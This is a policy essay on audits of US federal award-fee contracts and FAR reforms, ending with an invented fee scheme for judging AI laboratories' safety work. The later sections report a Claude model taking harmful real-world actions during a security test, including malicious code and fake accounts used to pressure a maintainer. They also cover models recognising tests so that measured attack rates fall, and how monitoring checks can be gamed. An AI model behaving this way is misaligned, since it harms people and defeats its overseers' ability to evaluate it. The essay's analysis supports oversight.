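GAO completed its next audit in May 2009, five months before the interim rule, so its results reflect the memoranda and not the rule. Its comparisons with earlier years use different samples.

| Measure | Before | After | Limits of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contracts using rollover | 52% | 4% | The first figure is an estimate for all such contracts active in fiscal 1999 to 2003. The second covers only 50 contracts: 40 from GAO's earlier audit or their successors, and 10 new ones. |
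| Award-fee share of Defense's cost-plus contracts | 40% in fiscal 2005 | 33% in fiscal 2008 | Both figures come from a federal database that often recorded contract types wrongly. |
| Median share of fee paid per period | 93% | 93% | GAO calculated the first from its sample. The Defense Department calculated the second from its own data for 2007. |

The difference in samples can't explain the drop in rollover. Even if the true figure for the earlier period was as low as 40 percent, that rate would mean about 20 of the 50 contracts used rollover, and only two (4 percent) did. Officials on the 40 older contracts may have been unusually careful, since GAO had already audited most of these programs. Still, an Air Force contracting officer told GAO that even if he wanted rollover, the fee-determining official would not allow it. Advice from headquarters had evidently changed what senior officials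 would approve.

Some programs continued to roll over fees. The contractor on a Defense Department contract for mobile radios had already earned more than $2 million in rolled-over fees, and program officials were still recommending more.

GAO estimated that limiting rollover would save over $450 million on eight programs between April 2006 and October 2010. That is about $100 million a year, compared with the $2.3 billion in award and incentive fees the department's contractors could earn in 2007. To calculate the savings, GAO projected what each program would have paid under its old rollover policy. For fiscal 2009 and 2010, it assumed contractors would miss as much fee as they had in the past. If evaluators gave higher scores once rollover was gone, contractors would have missed less fee and the savings would have been smaller.

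As award-fee contracts became less common, incentive-fee contracts rose from 15 to 19 percent of the department's cost-plus contracts, which is roughly what the reformers wanted. Fixed-fee contracts, whose fee doesn't depend on performance, rose from 36 to 40 percent, so for some programs the reforms may have replaced a weak incentive with none. Part of the decline in award-fee contracts could also be due to relabeling, because the database could list a contract with both an award fee and an incentive fee as a "combination".

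The unchanged median of 93 percent is weak evidence that the reforms failed, because the department ordered the data collection at the same time as it issued the April 2007 guidance and did not intend the figures to reflect that guidance. The figures are more useful as a baseline against which the department could have compared later years.

Outside the Defense Department and NASA, many officials did not know what OMB's guidance memorandum contained or that it existed. GAO met such officials at various levels of the Energy, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security departments. Homeland Security replied that its procurement office had immediately sent the memorandum to each component's policy director and added it to a training course. Both accounts may be true, since a memorandum can reach every policy office without reaching the contracting officers who write award-fee plans.

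GAO later marked all its recommendations from this audit as implemented. Health and Human Services banned rollover in new contracts in August 2009, and Energy sent its contracting offices guidance that October. GAO credited Homeland Security with revising its acquisition manual in June 2010 and listed four provisions, including a ban on award fee for work below "satisfactory", but three of the four had already been in the manual when GAO criticized it in 2009. The new FAR rules also applied to the department by then and covered the gaps, but a recommendation can be marked "implemented" simply because the required wording exists in some document.

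### Defense contracts in 2024

The Defense Department's inspector general returned to the subject in *Audit of the DoD's Oversight of Cost-Plus-Award-Fee Contracts* (2024). The auditors examined 27 of the 52 cost-plus-award-fee contracts that the department had identified as awarded in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. The 27 were worth $31.8 billion. The auditors had planned a random sample but abandoned it because the department's list was unreliable, so their results can't be projected to other contracts.

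Officials had paid award fees on 21 of the 27 contracts, and the auditors considered the fees properly justified on 18 of those. The process failed in a different way on each of the other three.

- An Army contracting officer calculated fees with a spreadsheet inherited from a predecessor. The contractor received a base fee averaging 7.18 percent, when its plan allowed 2 percent, and an award fee on costs that should not have earned any. The Army overpaid by at least $872,309.
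- A contractor for the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center worked for more than six months without an approved award-fee plan. The Air Force paid it the entire fee for the period, $1,978,267, with no record that it had earned the money.
- At the Air Force Space Systems Center, the award-fee board rated a contractor unsatisfactory and recommended no fee. The fee-determining official raised the rating to satisfactory and paid $187,160, without adequate written reasons.

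The official in the third case had the authority to overrule the board. After the audit, the Air Force reviewed the decision, found it appropriate and added supporting documents to the file. The inspector general agreed not to pursue the money if the new documents were good enough. A requirement to explain a decision is much weaker if officials can supply the explanation after an auditor asks for it.

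Fees were justified on 18 of 21 contracts, a better result than in the 1991 Air Force audit, which found fees without adequate evidence on 11 of 17. The contracts were very different, but record-keeping has probably improved. The later auditors mainly checked whether officials had set criteria, monitored the work and given a rating that matched the plan. They did not score the contractors' work themselves. For example, when one Navy contractor received 96 percent, they confirmed that the board had given specific examples to support that figure, but did not assess whether the work deserved it.

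Compliance with the administrative rules was poor. Officials had broken at least one rule on 21 of the 27 contracts, or 78 percent.

| Requirement | Contracts that broke it |
|---|---|
| Send the contractor its rating within 45 days | 14 |
| Hold 40 percent of the pool for the final evaluation, or get a waiver | 10 |
| Use the FAR's percentages for each rating | 5 |
| Justify the use of an award fee in writing | 4 |
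| Record the fee as a binding obligation only once the contractor has earned it | 2 |

Some of these breaches weaken the incentive directly. A Navy ship maintenance contractor received its rating 234 days after the evaluation period ended, about a year into its work on the next ship. The Navy blamed the contractor for taking more than 200 days to supply cost data. An Army contract had $87,616 left for the final evaluation instead of the required $360,032, so the contractor had little fee to lose at the end. Navy and Air Force officials said they hadn't known about the 40 percent rule, which had been in force for about a decade.

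The department and its agencies agreed with all 12 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the inspector general rejected two of the replies as inadequate. In one, the Army offered only to promise that its contracting staff would be "aware" of the requirements. The inspector general answered that awareness was no substitute for controls that catch violations.

### The Space Launch System

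NASA hired Boeing in 2012 to build the core stages of the Space Launch System, the rocket for its return to the Moon. The contract is a good test of the reforms because NASA awarded it after the new FAR rules took effect.

By August 2018, the expected delivery of the first core stage had slipped two and a half years, from June 2017 to December 2019. Boeing was on course to spend at least $8.9 billion through 2021, twice the amount originally planned, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Stages Contract* (2018). The inspector general attributed the problems largely to Boeing's poor performance, though extreme weather also caused some delay. Boeing had repeatedly underestimated the work and the number of skilled people it needed.

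NASA rated Boeing "excellent" in three evaluation periods and "very good" in three others. It paid the company $323 million, or 90 percent of the available award and incentive fees. Under the FAR's scale, both ratings require a contractor to have at least met its overall cost, schedule and technical requirements.

The inspector general concluded that NASA had inflated the scores, and he questioned nearly $64 million of the fee. Without that money, Boeing would still have received about 72 percent of the amount available.

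In 2019, GAO reported a lower rate for the same contract. NASA had paid Boeing about $146 million, or 81 percent of the available award fee, and had paid Lockheed Martin about $88 million, or 93 percent, for the Orion spacecraft, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *GAO Blasts NASA For Understating Cost Growth on SLS/Orion, NASA Shoots Back*. GAO's figure for Boeing differs from the inspector general's because GAO counted award fees from 2014 to 2018, while the inspector general went back to 2012 and included incentive fees. GAO acknowledged that NASA shared responsibility for the delays and overruns, and urged the agency to rely on objective criteria when it renegotiated the contracts.

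NASA's weighting of cost helps explain the high scores. Cost control typically made up only 25 percent of the evaluation on Space Launch System contracts, so large overruns had little effect on the fees, according to a later inspector general's report quoted in Ex Terra's *OIG Recommends Transition of SLS Production to Commercial Service Contract*. That is the minimum weight NASA's rules allow. A contractor that scored 50 on cost and 95 on everything else would have a total of about 84, which still counts as "very good".

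The FAR has evaluators judge performance in the aggregate, so they can decide that good engineering makes up for a doubled budget.

NASA accepted six of the inspector general's seven recommendations in 2018. It rejected the other, which would have brought back separate ratings by the contracting officer's representative and the technical monitors. Those ratings would have shown whether the final score was higher than the people who watched the work most closely had given.

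Auditors continued to object to NASA's ratings on the same rocket. In *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts*, the agency's inspector general questioned $19.8 million in award fees paid to Aerojet Rocketdyne for adapting old Space Shuttle engines. NASA had rated the company "very good" when it had finished five of 16 engines, according to the summary reprinted by New Space Economy. Because the contract was for finished hardware, NASA could in principle still lower the fee at the final evaluation.

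Another audit covered a more powerful version of the rocket and described poor quality control and inadequately trained workers at Boeing. The inspector general recommended financial penalties. NASA declined, saying it would rely on the contract's award-fee provisions, and the inspector general disputed that decision, according to Flying's *NASA Investigation Finds Boeing Hindering Americans' Return to Moon*. That would be reasonable if NASA's evaluators cut the fee for bad work, but their record with Boeing up to 2018 gives little reason to expect them to.

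These cases all come from one rocket program that auditors chose because it was in trouble, so they don't show how NASA rates contractors in general. Recent audits elsewhere have sometimes dealt with other matters. In one published by the Energy Department's inspector general, auditors questioned about $9.9 million in award fees for fiscal 2021 and 2022. They objected that the contractor had included the fee among its general and administrative costs, and did not dispute its rating.

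### The rules in late 2026

The reforms have survived an effort to shorten the FAR drastically. An April 2025 executive order directed officials to keep only the parts that were required by statute or "essential to sound procurement". Edwards (2025) reported that the FAR Council had released its new text on contract types by October 8 of that year. Agencies then adopted the text through deviations, the first of two phases described in *Decoding the FAR Overhaul*. The second phase, formal rulemaking, was still under way in late 2026.

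*FAR Overhaul* keeps the rating scale, the award-fee plan and board, and the bans on rollover and on award fees for work that is unsatisfactory overall. Officials must still record the basis for each fee, and agencies must still collect data on whether the fees are effective. The drafters kept the rollover ban even though Congress had never required a complete one, either because they considered it essential or because they saw no reason to reconsider it.

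The Defense Department kept its additional rules too. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16* (2026), in effect since March 16, requires programs to hold 40 percent of the pool for the final evaluation unless the head of the contracting activity personally approves less. Officials have 45 days to give the contractor its rating, and the base fee can't exceed 3 percent of estimated cost. These include the two rules the inspector general had found officials breaking most often.

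The larger change in 2026 was the executive order that made fixed-price contracts the default and required agency heads to justify most large exceptions. The FAR Council asked agencies to update their deviations by July 15. But the order exempts research and development, as well as the development of major systems before production begins. The four weapons programs that GAO singled out in 2005 were all in development, so the order would probably have exempted most of their work. The order is more likely to reduce award fees on services, where an agency can often describe the job well enough to fix a price.

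### Why the limit on rollover worked best

Rollover is easy to see in the records because moving unearned fee into a later period requires someone to change the amount available. An auditor can find that change without understanding the technology being bought, and a senior official can refuse the rollover without disputing anyone's judgment of the contractor.

Other rules are just as easy to check, yet officials often broke them. An auditor needs only simple arithmetic to tell whether a program held back 40 percent of its pool. Officials may have followed the rollover rule more often because they could comply without knowing it. A contracting officer who has never heard of rollover probably won't use it, but will probably break the 40 percent requirement if no one has mentioned it.

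A ban on one practice can also lead officials to adopt another with the same effect. NASA's final evaluations let contractors recover fee they had lost earlier, and NASA twice postponed evaluations that would probably have gone badly. The Defense Department's 2011 rules dealt with part of this problem by making each period's payment depend on that period's evaluation. Only three parties commented on the proposed rules, according to the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplements*.

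Instructions to score more strictly are much harder to enforce. Since 2016, Defense Department guidance has described contractors as starting each period with zero percent of the fee and working up. Contracting officers told Snyder the opposite in 2001, that contractors started at 100 percent and lost fee from there. But a score of 93 does not show whether the evaluator started at zero or at 100. The FAR's rating scale has the same weakness, because it fixes how much an "excellent" contractor can earn, but an official who wants to pay 95 percent can still call the work excellent.

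Comparing scores across contracts might do more to lower ratings. GAO found in 2009 that at the Missile Defense Agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration and one Air Force command, a senior executive decided the fees and compared the results of several contracts. One missile-defense program was also testing software that adjusted for evaluators who scored unusually high or low, though not everyone at the agency thought it was useful. GAO did not report whether either practice lowered ratings.

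### Effects on program results

No government-wide or department-wide study appears to have measured whether the new rules made programs cheaper, faster or better. GAO estimated savings from limiting rollover, but those savings don't show that any contractor worked harder because it could no longer earn a missed fee in a later period.

Congress told the Defense Department to develop such measures in 2006, and the FAR has required every agency to do so since 2009. That year, GAO found that none of the five agencies it examined had a method, although the Defense Department had tried to develop one.

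In 2024, the department still didn't know how many award-fee contracts it had or how much it had paid on them. The main federal procurement database lists only one type for each contract and does not record award fees. A second system contained at least 27,030 line items for cost-plus-award-fee work, but only 710 gave a value for the fee. For one contract, it listed the same potential fee of $120,325,753 on four items, whose true values ranged from $48,960 to $3,177,050. When Congress asked about fees paid to contractors with documented performance problems, officials had to gather the figures by hand and missed the initial deadline.

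Because of these gaps, the department also can't readily calculate a new median to compare with the 93 percent it reported for 2007. The department promised to improve its data. When DoD OIG recommended that it also evaluate whether award fees worked, the official in charge of pricing and contracting policy agreed, but said effectiveness had to be determined case by case because every contract was different. The inspector general left the recommendation unresolved because the official did not explain how anyone would do the evaluation.

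The official had a point, but the reforms did make a comparison possible. The April 2007 guidance applied to contracts signed from August 1 of that year, so researchers could compare later cost growth and delays in similar programs that signed shortly before and after that date. They would have to allow for programs that changed contract type to avoid the new rules, and for older programs, such as the Joint Strike Fighter, that adopted some of the changes voluntarily. They would also have few contracts to compare. By the time of GAO's 2009 audit, only ten defense award-fee contracts worth more than $10 million had been signed under the new guidance and had gone through an evaluation.

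## Judging an AI laboratory's safety effort by panel

Suppose several governments jointly hire private laboratories to build advanced AI. They reimburse each laboratory's costs and pay it a fee, part of which depends on how a panel judges its safety work. Safety work is hard to specify, so an award fee seems to suit it. But the panel would face a harder version of the problem at Rocky Flats, where a contractor earned excellent environmental scores while breaking environmental law.

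Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed some parts of this arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in laboratories, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of development generally. None of them is a fee, so the payment terms below are invented.

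### How outsiders judge laboratories now

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies twice a year. For the summer edition, a panel of technical and governance experts assessed nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute publishes the grades to put reputational pressure on companies.

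The panel sees mainly what companies choose to disclose. For the previous edition, it worked from public material and a survey that only five of the eight companies had answered, Fortune (2025) reported. The scores combine assessments of technical risk, governance and transparency, and don't certify how safely any model performs in use, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

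A panel without inside access can still learn something important from public material. The summer reviewers, for example, said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examines companies more closely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that their developers did not intend. The three METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

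Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal report included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A panel that scored the monitoring from the public report would probably have scored it too high.

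The review also shows that a fee for low risk can reward a laboratory for something other than its safety work, since a model may be safe mainly because it isn't very capable. If the laboratory then made a more capable model and did the same safety work, it could lose the fee.

METR's access and Anthropic's control over what METR published varied between pieces of work. The other two pieces in the table are METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and METR's summary of tests on the model Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026).

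| METR's work | What METR could examine | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risk | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it, though it redacted nothing |
| Assessment of AI's effect on research | Extensive private data | Redact private information, which removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model and some company information | Review and edit it, with METR approving the final version |

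Anthropic said it made the redactions in the second case to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. Readers therefore know the conclusions and know that they can't check most of the best evidence.

METR gained closer access to Anthropic on October 15, 2026. Six of its staff received company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. Amodei (2026) had committed the company to this arrangement in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

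An earlier episode suggests that outside evaluators can help before they judge anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did during a test, and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. It missed a fourth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found the transcripts of the fourth incident in August while collecting records to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

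### How the recorded failures would appear

A plan could reward the number of safety researchers, the hours of training or the punctual delivery of risk reports, because documents and staffing are always available to score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends eight claims about misalignment, describes the company's monitoring at length and includes Claude's review of the assessment. Someone scoring thoroughness might well rate it excellent. Jurkovic and colleagues asked whether the report proved what it needed to, and judged it much more harshly.

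High pay for adequate work would be hard to identify, because there is no agreed standard of adequate safety. At the Energy Department's Office of Science, a C earned a contractor up to 38 percent of its fee. The safety index gave two leading laboratories a C, but its reviewers were not grading them against a contract. A project would have to decide what it expects before it could decide how much of the fee a C should earn.

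The money would matter less than it did on defense contracts, because an extra $40 million is a small loss to a project that spends billions. The greater danger is that other people would take a high score as proof that the model was safe. An Energy Department task force found that high award-fee ratings had misled one of the department's contractors in Ohio in much the same way.

A laboratory whose model fails a safety test will fix the fault and try again, as it should, but repeated attempts make the test less informative. If an unsafe model has a 20 percent chance of passing by luck, and the laboratory submits five slightly different versions whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. When a weapons contractor succeeded on the second try, the government at least had a completed milestone, whereas an AI project might have only a model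 that had learned to pass the test.

Laboratories can also change the thresholds they are judged against. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists new thresholds for when AI can automate AI research and when it can help develop biological and chemical weapons. A company that writes its own thresholds has an interest in where they lie, though a revised threshold may be stricter or better founded than the old one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

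A panel would have trouble staying independent of the project. If the governments that own the project also appoint the panel, its members may also want the project to finish ahead of a rival. Experts from outside government may have ties to the laboratories. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quoted METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them.

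The point about authority is persuasive, since a company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave. The social ties are also a conflict of interest, although METR's reviews don't seem to show favoritism. A contract could give a panel a legal right of access and forbid its members to have such ties, though that would leave fewer experts to choose from.

An official could also overrule a strict panel, as happened when EG&G took over Rocky Flats. If a panel rated a laboratory's safety work inadequate just after the laboratory had spent a year training a model, the director might add ten points for "progress" and honestly believe the laboratory deserved them. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can return the next month and find the same leaking drums, but a later inspection of an AI project may be too late if its model is already in use.

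Of these failures, scoring effort would probably do the most damage to an AI project, followed by a panel that depends on the project. An aircraft that arrives three years late embarrasses everyone who praised its contractor, but a laboratory with poor safeguards may go a year without an incident that exposes them.

### Harm that may never appear

Paying for results instead of scoring effort would work poorly here, because the most important result is the absence of a disaster. Suppose a safety program would reduce the yearly chance of a disaster from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent and cost the laboratory $10 million in lost profit. If the laboratory would lose a $100 million fee in a disaster, the program would save it an expected $400,000 (0.004 × $100 million), so it would lose money by running the program. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the program would be worth $400 million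 to everyone else.

The panel therefore has to rely on tests, and testing for rare behavior takes many runs. If a model does nothing harmful in *n* independent runs, its true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 percent confidence level. After 43 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs.

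The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did 43 such runs with Claude Mythos 5 in an evaluation that came to light as an incident in July 2026. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says the tests were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. In nine runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found that no harm had resulted.

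In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI replayed the scenario. The model attacked just as often when researchers told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when they asked it separately, it often called such an attack harmful. A panel that scored a laboratory on its model's answers to ethical questions would have learned little about what the model did.

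Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have behaved better because Anthropic had made them safer, because they recognized the test, or for both reasons. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had warned that such recognition might weaken the results of alignment tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

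A simple formula shows what this could do to a fee. Let *a* be the share of runs in which a model attacks when it believes the situation is real, and *r* the share of tests it recognizes. If it never attacks in a test it recognizes, the rate that evaluators measure is

*m* = *a*(1 − *r*)

| Invented model | Attacks when it believes the situation is real | Tests it recognizes | Measured attack rate |
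|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Newer | 20% | 60% | 8% |

The measured rate falls by more than half, although the newer model is just as dangerous in real use. A laboratory paid to lower its measured rate could earn the money without anyone cheating. Training that penalizes bad behavior in tests might teach the model to recognize tests, and the staff might sincerely believe they had made it safer.

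### A $100 million safety fee under two plans

All the figures in this example are invented. A laboratory can earn up to $100 million a year for safety, on top of its costs, and officials evaluate it every six months. It writes good safety documents, fills all its safety posts and answers the project office promptly. But it is weak at monitoring, which is meant to notice when its AI agents do something harmful.

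To test the monitoring, outsiders insert 100 disguised harmful actions into the agents' activity records and count how many the system catches. It catches 60 in the first half of the year and 80 in the second. This test partly avoids the problem of recognition, because the outsiders write the harmful actions themselves and don't need a model to misbehave. A monitor that is itself an AI model might still learn to recognize planted actions.

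The first plan, called the effort plan here, resembles those that auditors criticized. Project office staff score the laboratory, which earns 1 percent of the $50 million available for the half-year for each point. Officials roll over all unearned fee once.

| Criterion in the effort plan | Weight | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety documents | 30% | 95 | 95 |
| Staffing and training | 30% | 95 | 95 |
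| Cooperation with the project office | 20% | 95 | 95 |
| Planted actions caught | 20% | 60 | 80 |
| Weighted score | | 88 | 92 |

The laboratory earns $44 million for the first half and $46 million for the second. It also earns 92 percent of the $6 million that officials rolled over, or $5.5 million, for a total of $95.5 million. Its monitoring missed four in ten harmful actions in the first six months and two in ten in the next six.

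Under the results plan, half of the fee depends on how many planted actions the laboratory catches. The laboratory earns nothing for the first 60 and $625,000 for each one after that, up to $25 million per half-year. The payment rises gradually because a single passing mark would make one action worth millions.

Another $30 million depends on the panel's judgment of work that can't be measured by counting, such as how well the laboratory analyzes risks and how honestly it reports incidents. The panel uses the Federal Acquisition Regulation's scale, on which satisfactory work earns at most half of the available fee. The project holds back the last $20 million for a final evaluation three years later. It does not carry unearned fee over to later periods, and it can recover fee from any period in which the laboratory turns out to have missed or hidden a serious incident.

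A body outside the project appoints the panel's members for fixed terms and has them score several laboratories, so that they can compare the scores. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a precedent for comparing laboratories, since it covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The panel publishes every score with its reasons and discloses when it has had to withhold important evidence. The project's director may appeal against a score but can't change it.

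In the first half, the panel rates the judged work satisfactory and pays 50 percent of the $15 million available. In the second half, it rates the work very good and pays 80 percent.

| Payment | Effort plan | Results plan |
|---|---|---|
| First half | $44.0 million | $7.5 million |
| Second half | $46.0 million | $24.5 million |
| Rolled-over fee | $5.5 million | None |
| Final evaluation, if nothing has come to light | None | $20.0 million |
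| Total | $95.5 million | $52.0 million |
| Total if a serious first-half incident emerges later | $95.5 million | $24.5 million |

In the last row, the laboratory loses the final $20 million and repays the $7.5 million it earned for the first half, while under the effort plan it keeps everything.

The two plans differ more in incentives than in payments. Suppose the laboratory could have caught 90 planted actions in the first half by assigning better engineers, at a cost of $5 million in profit elsewhere. Under the effort plan, its score would have risen by six points, worth $3 million. But because the laboratory recovers 92 percent of whatever it fails to earn, its net gain from the improvement would have been only $240,000. Under the results plan, it would have gained $18.75 million.

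The results plan probably wouldn't save the project money. Air Force contractors bid assuming they would collect most of the fee, and laboratories would presumably do the same. To pay this laboratory $95.5 million for the same work, the project would have to offer a fee pool of about $184 million. In return for the extra cost, the laboratory would have a stronger reason to fix the monitoring.

Recoverable fee can discourage a laboratory from looking for incidents. Anthropic widened its search from thousands of transcripts to hundreds of millions without knowing what it would find. A laboratory with $27.5 million at risk might prefer a narrower search.

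The project could charge less for incidents that the laboratory reports itself. If the laboratory thinks outsiders have a 20 percent chance of finding an incident, hiding it costs an expected $5.5 million (0.2 × $27.5 million), so the charge for reporting it has to be lower than that. A better chance of discovery would let the project charge more for reported incidents, which is another argument for evaluators who can search the records themselves.

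The panel would also have to decide who was at fault. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude was working on tests built by an outside partner. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. A laboratory could fairly ask the panel to take these circumstances into account.

### Whether a panel could be strict and fair

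METR's reviews weaken the expectation that any panel will drift toward scores in the nineties. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's October review was similarly critical, and in November it disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. METR doesn't manage Anthropic's projects, so it has no delay to excuse or program to defend. The index's reviewers, who are also outsiders, gave no company a grade above C+.

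But neither group decides how much a laboratory earns, and the raters in Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment became more lenient when pay was at stake. A laboratory with $100 million at stake would also contest every low score with lawyers and data. METR's work for the Mythos 5.2 summary was unpaid, and the panel's members would likewise need to have no financial interest in the result.

Strict reviewers aren't necessarily accurate, either. People who choose to evaluate AI risks for a living may be more worried about them than most, and a laboratory could reasonably object to a panel made up entirely of its critics. Having the panel score several laboratories would show whether one member is unusually harsh or lenient, but not whether the whole panel is.

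Laboratories could game even the results plan. Staff might learn what planted actions look like and tune the monitoring to catch those while real ones got through. To prevent this, the outsiders could write new actions for every test, base some on real incidents and keep the collection secret. They could also check the monitoring against ordinary records, without knowing in advance what they would find. These measures would take skilled people and would give the laboratory less information about what to improve.

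Tests also measure only what someone has thought to test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether models sabotage safety research. A laboratory that invented such a test would have done valuable work, but it would have earned nothing under a plan that paid only for results on existing tests. A team that found a new danger in its own model would also earn nothing under that plan, and the finding would make its laboratory look worse. The $30 million for judged work in the results plan is meant to reward both kinds of work.

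The panel has to judge only the subject it was given. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". The criticism may be fair, but it concerns how people use AI more than whether the laboratory can control it. If a fee plan scored use and control under one heading, a laboratory could make up for weak monitoring by turning down a military contract.

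### A condition instead of a fee

A fee of any size may be the wrong way to address the most severe risks. Suppose a laboratory would lose $500 million in other sales by delaying a model for three months to make it safe. It would make more money by releasing the model and forfeiting the entire $100 million fee. Defense contractors could make a similar calculation when they expected production profits to outweigh the development fee.

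A pass-or-fail condition removes that choice. The project could forbid a laboratory from training or releasing its next model until it shows that the current one meets certain requirements. Amodei's November outline contains two conditions of roughly this kind. The government would have the power to block risky training, and a laboratory would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An auditor can check a waiting period by comparing dates, though laboratories would surely argue about which models count as "much stronger".

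Conditions are harder to apply when they depend on judgment, and the outcome then depends largely on who has the burden of proof. METR's October reviewers thought the risk was probably low but that Anthropic had not come close to establishing this. Based on that review, the project would stop if the laboratory had to prove that its model is safe, but continue if the government had to prove that the model is dangerous.

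Officials may also be reluctant to fail a laboratory. Those who decided award fees almost never withheld a whole fee, and halting a project is a far bigger step. The pressure to pass the laboratory would be greatest on the day of the decision, when it had finished an expensive model and a competitor was close behind.

A project could both set a condition for dangers it can't accept and pay a fee for safety work beyond that minimum. In the invented contract, the laboratory might have to catch at least 70 planted actions before it could give its agents access to anything important. It would have failed in the first half of the year and passed in the second, and the fee would still give it a reason to improve from 80 to 90. The contract would have to specify who may waive the condition and require them to publish their reasons before the agents get that access.
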